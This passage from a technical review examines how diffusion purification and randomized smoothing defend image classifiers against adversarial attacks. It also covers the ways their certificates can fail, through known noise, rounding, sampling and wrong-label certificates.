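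The fair test depends on how the system runs. If it draws fresh secret noise for every input, the relevant figure is accuracy under unknown noise, because the attacker cannot fit a perturbation to that noise. Accuracy under known noise is the right measure for a system that reuses a seed that could leak. Fresh noise protects a single-run system less when the attacker can try again. A purifier that handles an attacked image correctly 90% of the time has a 65% chance of failing at least once in ten attempts.

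A known random seed also affects smoothing certificates. The error probability of the system's finite vote holds only if the attacker chose δ without knowing the noise. An attacker who knows the seed can fit δ to the particular noisy copies, so the finite vote may change inside the certified radius even though the infinite vote doesn't.

### What purifiers do to a perturbation

Many arguments for purification assume that it brings an attacked image back to the clean one. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, from July 2026, examined this by moving every pixel value of a clean image up or down at random by 16/255. It averaged ten purifications of each of five such images and compared the results with the averaged purification of the clean image. The study sorted pixel values into three groups:

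- *purified*, if the output moved by at most 2/255 in all five cases
- *smooth*, if it always moved further and in the same direction, even though the noise at that pixel had both signs
- *sensitive*, in all other cases

The resulting maps had more smooth locations than purified ones, so the study concluded that purifiers rarely reverse a perturbation and more often weaken or redirect it. It inferred this from the maps without measuring how often each outcome occurred, and random noise may behave differently from an attack. The maps also compare P(x + δ) with P(x) rather than with x. At a purified location the two outputs are close, but both could be far from the clean image.

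*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* reports that attacked CIFAR-10 images lay at an average l2 distance of 1.08 from the clean image x before purification and 3.64 after it, or 2.81 with a deterministic reverse process. A recovery certificate for a typical image would therefore need a classifier with a radius of about 3 or 4 at x, but certified classifiers on CIFAR-10 usually have radii of about 1 or less.

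Average contraction is not enough to certify robustness. The same study found that, with the noise held fixed, purification shrank a neighbourhood of images from an l2 radius of 1.00 to 0.24. If every perturbation shrank by this factor, a classifier with a radius of 0.26 at P(x) would withstand an attack of l2 size 1.08, the average size of the l∞ attacks. But attacks with known noise reduced the smaller purifier's accuracy to 16.8%. Either the classifier's radius around purified images is often below 0.26, or the attacks use directions that shrink much less than average.

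The study's analysis supports the second explanation. It finds that diffusion models mainly compress changes that make an image look unnatural and largely preserve changes from one natural image to another. An average over random neighbours therefore cannot serve as the Lipschitz constant in a proof.

Purifiers that respond in similar ways can also share weaknesses. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* built perturbations against a diffusion purifier with only three denoising steps, then applied them to eight other purifiers in front of the same, known classifier. The l∞ budget was 4/255, and every system had classified all 500 test images correctly before the attack. The perturbations changed the prediction for 58.0% to 96.2% of images across the eight purifiers, so hiding which purifier a system uses is weak protection. With DiffPure, they changed the prediction for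 63.6% of images, compared with 6.0% for perturbations built against the classifier alone.

### Comparing certified and attacked accuracy

The clearest comparison would measure certified accuracy and accuracy under attack for the same smoothed pipeline, but such measurements are scarce. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) states that the tightness of certified bounds is not well enough understood. In one example, Levine and Feizi's masking defence on MNIST, the median certified radius is 8 pixels and the median successful attack is about 31 pixels. These figures do not show how much of the gap comes from a loose proof and how much from a weak attack.

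For diffusion models, the most comparable empirical and certified figures come from different pipelines. On CIFAR-10 with an l2 budget of 0.5, DiffPure kept 75.78% accuracy under the 20-step attack of Liu and colleagues. One-step diffusion with an unmodified Wide-ResNet of similar size has a certified accuracy of 55.7% at that radius. The 20-point difference is partly due to different noise levels and denoising methods. DiffPure's accuracy was also measured on a single run, whereas the certified classifier takes a majority vote.

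The accuracy of a vote over many runs can differ widely from the average accuracy of single runs. Suppose single runs are correct 45.83% of the time on a set of attacked images. If some images are classified correctly in just over half of their runs and the rest in none, the vote is correct on almost 92% of images. If every image is classified correctly in 45.83% of its runs and its other runs all agree on one wrong class, the vote is correct on none. An attack on a smoothed pipeline therefore has to target the vote and be evaluated on its result.

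Even when the attack and the certificate cover the same pipeline, a gap between their results can come from a weak attack, a loose proof or too few noisy copies. For a two-class linear classifier, the smoothing radius is exact, so any gap beyond sampling error comes from the attack. In the one-dimensional example of Cohen and colleagues, no attack can succeed, so the whole gap comes from the proof.

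For real pipelines, evaluators can measure the effect of sampling by using more copies, but they cannot fully separate the effect of a weak attack from that of a loose proof. If R = 1.16 and the best attack found has size 1.5, either could explain the gap. A stronger attack that succeeds at 1.2 would show that the proof was nearly tight for that image. DiffPure lost 7 points in l∞ when the attack grew from 20 steps to 200, which suggests that weak attacks account for some of the gap in l2 as well.

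### False certificates from rounding

The proofs in earlier sections assume exact real arithmetic, but computers round numbers. A computed radius can therefore be larger than the true one and contain an input with a different prediction. Jin and colleagues searched for such inputs just inside the computed radius, measuring distance either with ordinary rounded arithmetic or with a strict upper bound that allows for rounding. The table shows how often they succeeded.

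| Certified model | Ordinary distance | Strict distance |
|---|---|---|
| Random linear classifiers | about 50% | about 5% |
| Linear classifiers trained on MNIST | up to 23.24% | up to 0.16% |
| Small network, β-CROWN (bound propagation) | 2.6% | not tested |
| Small network, mixed-integer solver | 15.83% | not tested |
| Randomized smoothing on MNIST | up to 21.11% | not tested |

The smoothing figure is far above the 0.1% failure probability that the certifier allowed for sampling. But all the neural-network results use the ordinary distance, so some perturbations may actually have been slightly longer than the radius. For the trained linear classifiers, using the strict distance removed nearly all of the violations.

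Rounding is most dangerous when a certificate is tight. Jin and colleagues describe one violation that came from an error in the 13th decimal place. If a diffusion pipeline's true radius exceeds its certified one by 0.1, an error of that size would not invalidate the certificate, but usually nobody can prove that such a margin exists. Subtracting a small constant from every radius does not always solve the problem, because the rounding error grows with the number of values and operations. In an artificial linear classifier with very large inputs, the error reached about 1,000.

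Jin and colleagues propose interval arithmetic, which replaces every number with a lower and an upper limit and rounds outward at each step. The lower end of the final interval is a sound radius if the original formula was sound. For random linear classifiers, interval arithmetic reduced the attack's success rate to 0%.

Interval arithmetic is easy to apply to σΦ⁻¹(p_A), but it does not make the computer's noise exactly Gaussian. After rounding, noisy copies of x and x + δ can fall on slightly different sets of numbers. In principle, a pipeline could use that difference to tell them apart, which would violate an assumption of the smoothing proof. If each submodel always gives the same answer for the same input, the partition vote avoids these problems because its certificate is computed from whole-number vote counts.

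### False certificates from sampling

Using few noisy copies does not by itself invalidate a smoothing certificate, because the binomial lower bound on p_A is valid for any number of copies. The certificate fails if the software uses the observed share of votes instead of that bound.

Suppose σ = 0.5 and the true p_A is 0.95, which gives a radius of 0.82. With 100 copies, there is a 3.7% chance that at least 99 agree. Software that uses the observed share would then report a radius of 1.16 for 99 votes and an infinite radius for 100. The proper bound gives 0.67 for 99 votes and 0.75 for 100. The usual normal approximation also fails for a unanimous vote, because it estimates the sampling error as zero. Adding copies until the result looks good enough also invalidates α, which is valid only if the number of copies is fixed in advance.

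An attacker inside the certified radius can bring the vote near a tie. If the leading class keeps only 51% of the vote over infinitely many copies, then with two classes and 100 copies it loses about 38% of the time. A system that skips the abstention test will therefore return wrong answers within the radius, even when the certificate is correct.

### Valid certificates for wrong labels

Some attacks exploit how people interpret a certificate without violating the theorem behind it. In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) made large but visually subtle changes to images so that the classifier gave a wrong label and the certifier issued a large radius for it. They say the attack does not invalidate the certificates, but warn against treating a certificate as evidence that the label is correct.

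Vo, Haq and colleagues (2026), in *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defenses with Ghost Certificates*, used imperceptible changes concentrated in selected regions of an image to obtain certificates for the wrong class. On ImageNet, their attack worked against defences including DensePure, and the certified radius for the wrong class could be larger than the original image's radius for its own class. They describe this as bypassing certified defences, but the guarantee that the prediction is constant around each image still holds.

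The geometry shows why. Suppose the clean image x has a certified radius R_x and the altered image z has a radius R_z for a different class. No input can have both predictions, so the two certified balls cannot overlap, and

‖z − x‖ ≥ R_x + R_z

If the wrong label has the larger radius, the attacker must have moved the image by more than 2R_x, which is well outside the range that the certificate at x covers.

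Such a change can still be invisible. With R_x = 0.5 and R_z = 0.6, the l2 distance must be at least 1.1, which is about 0.7 of a brightness step per value when spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image. Larger radii do not prevent this, since radii of 2.0 and 2.1 require only 2.7 steps per value.

An attacker who stops just past the class boundary gets a certified radius close to zero, which would probably prompt further inspection, according to *Et Tu Certifications*. To get a large false certificate, the attacker must move the input further into the wrong class. The first section's rule of accepting only certificates with R ≥ ε therefore blocks such attacks within the budget ε.

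This protection requires a certified radius large enough to cover realistic attacks. Covering changes of up to 4/255 per value on a 224 × 224 image requires an l2 radius of 6.09, about twice the largest in the ImageNet results.
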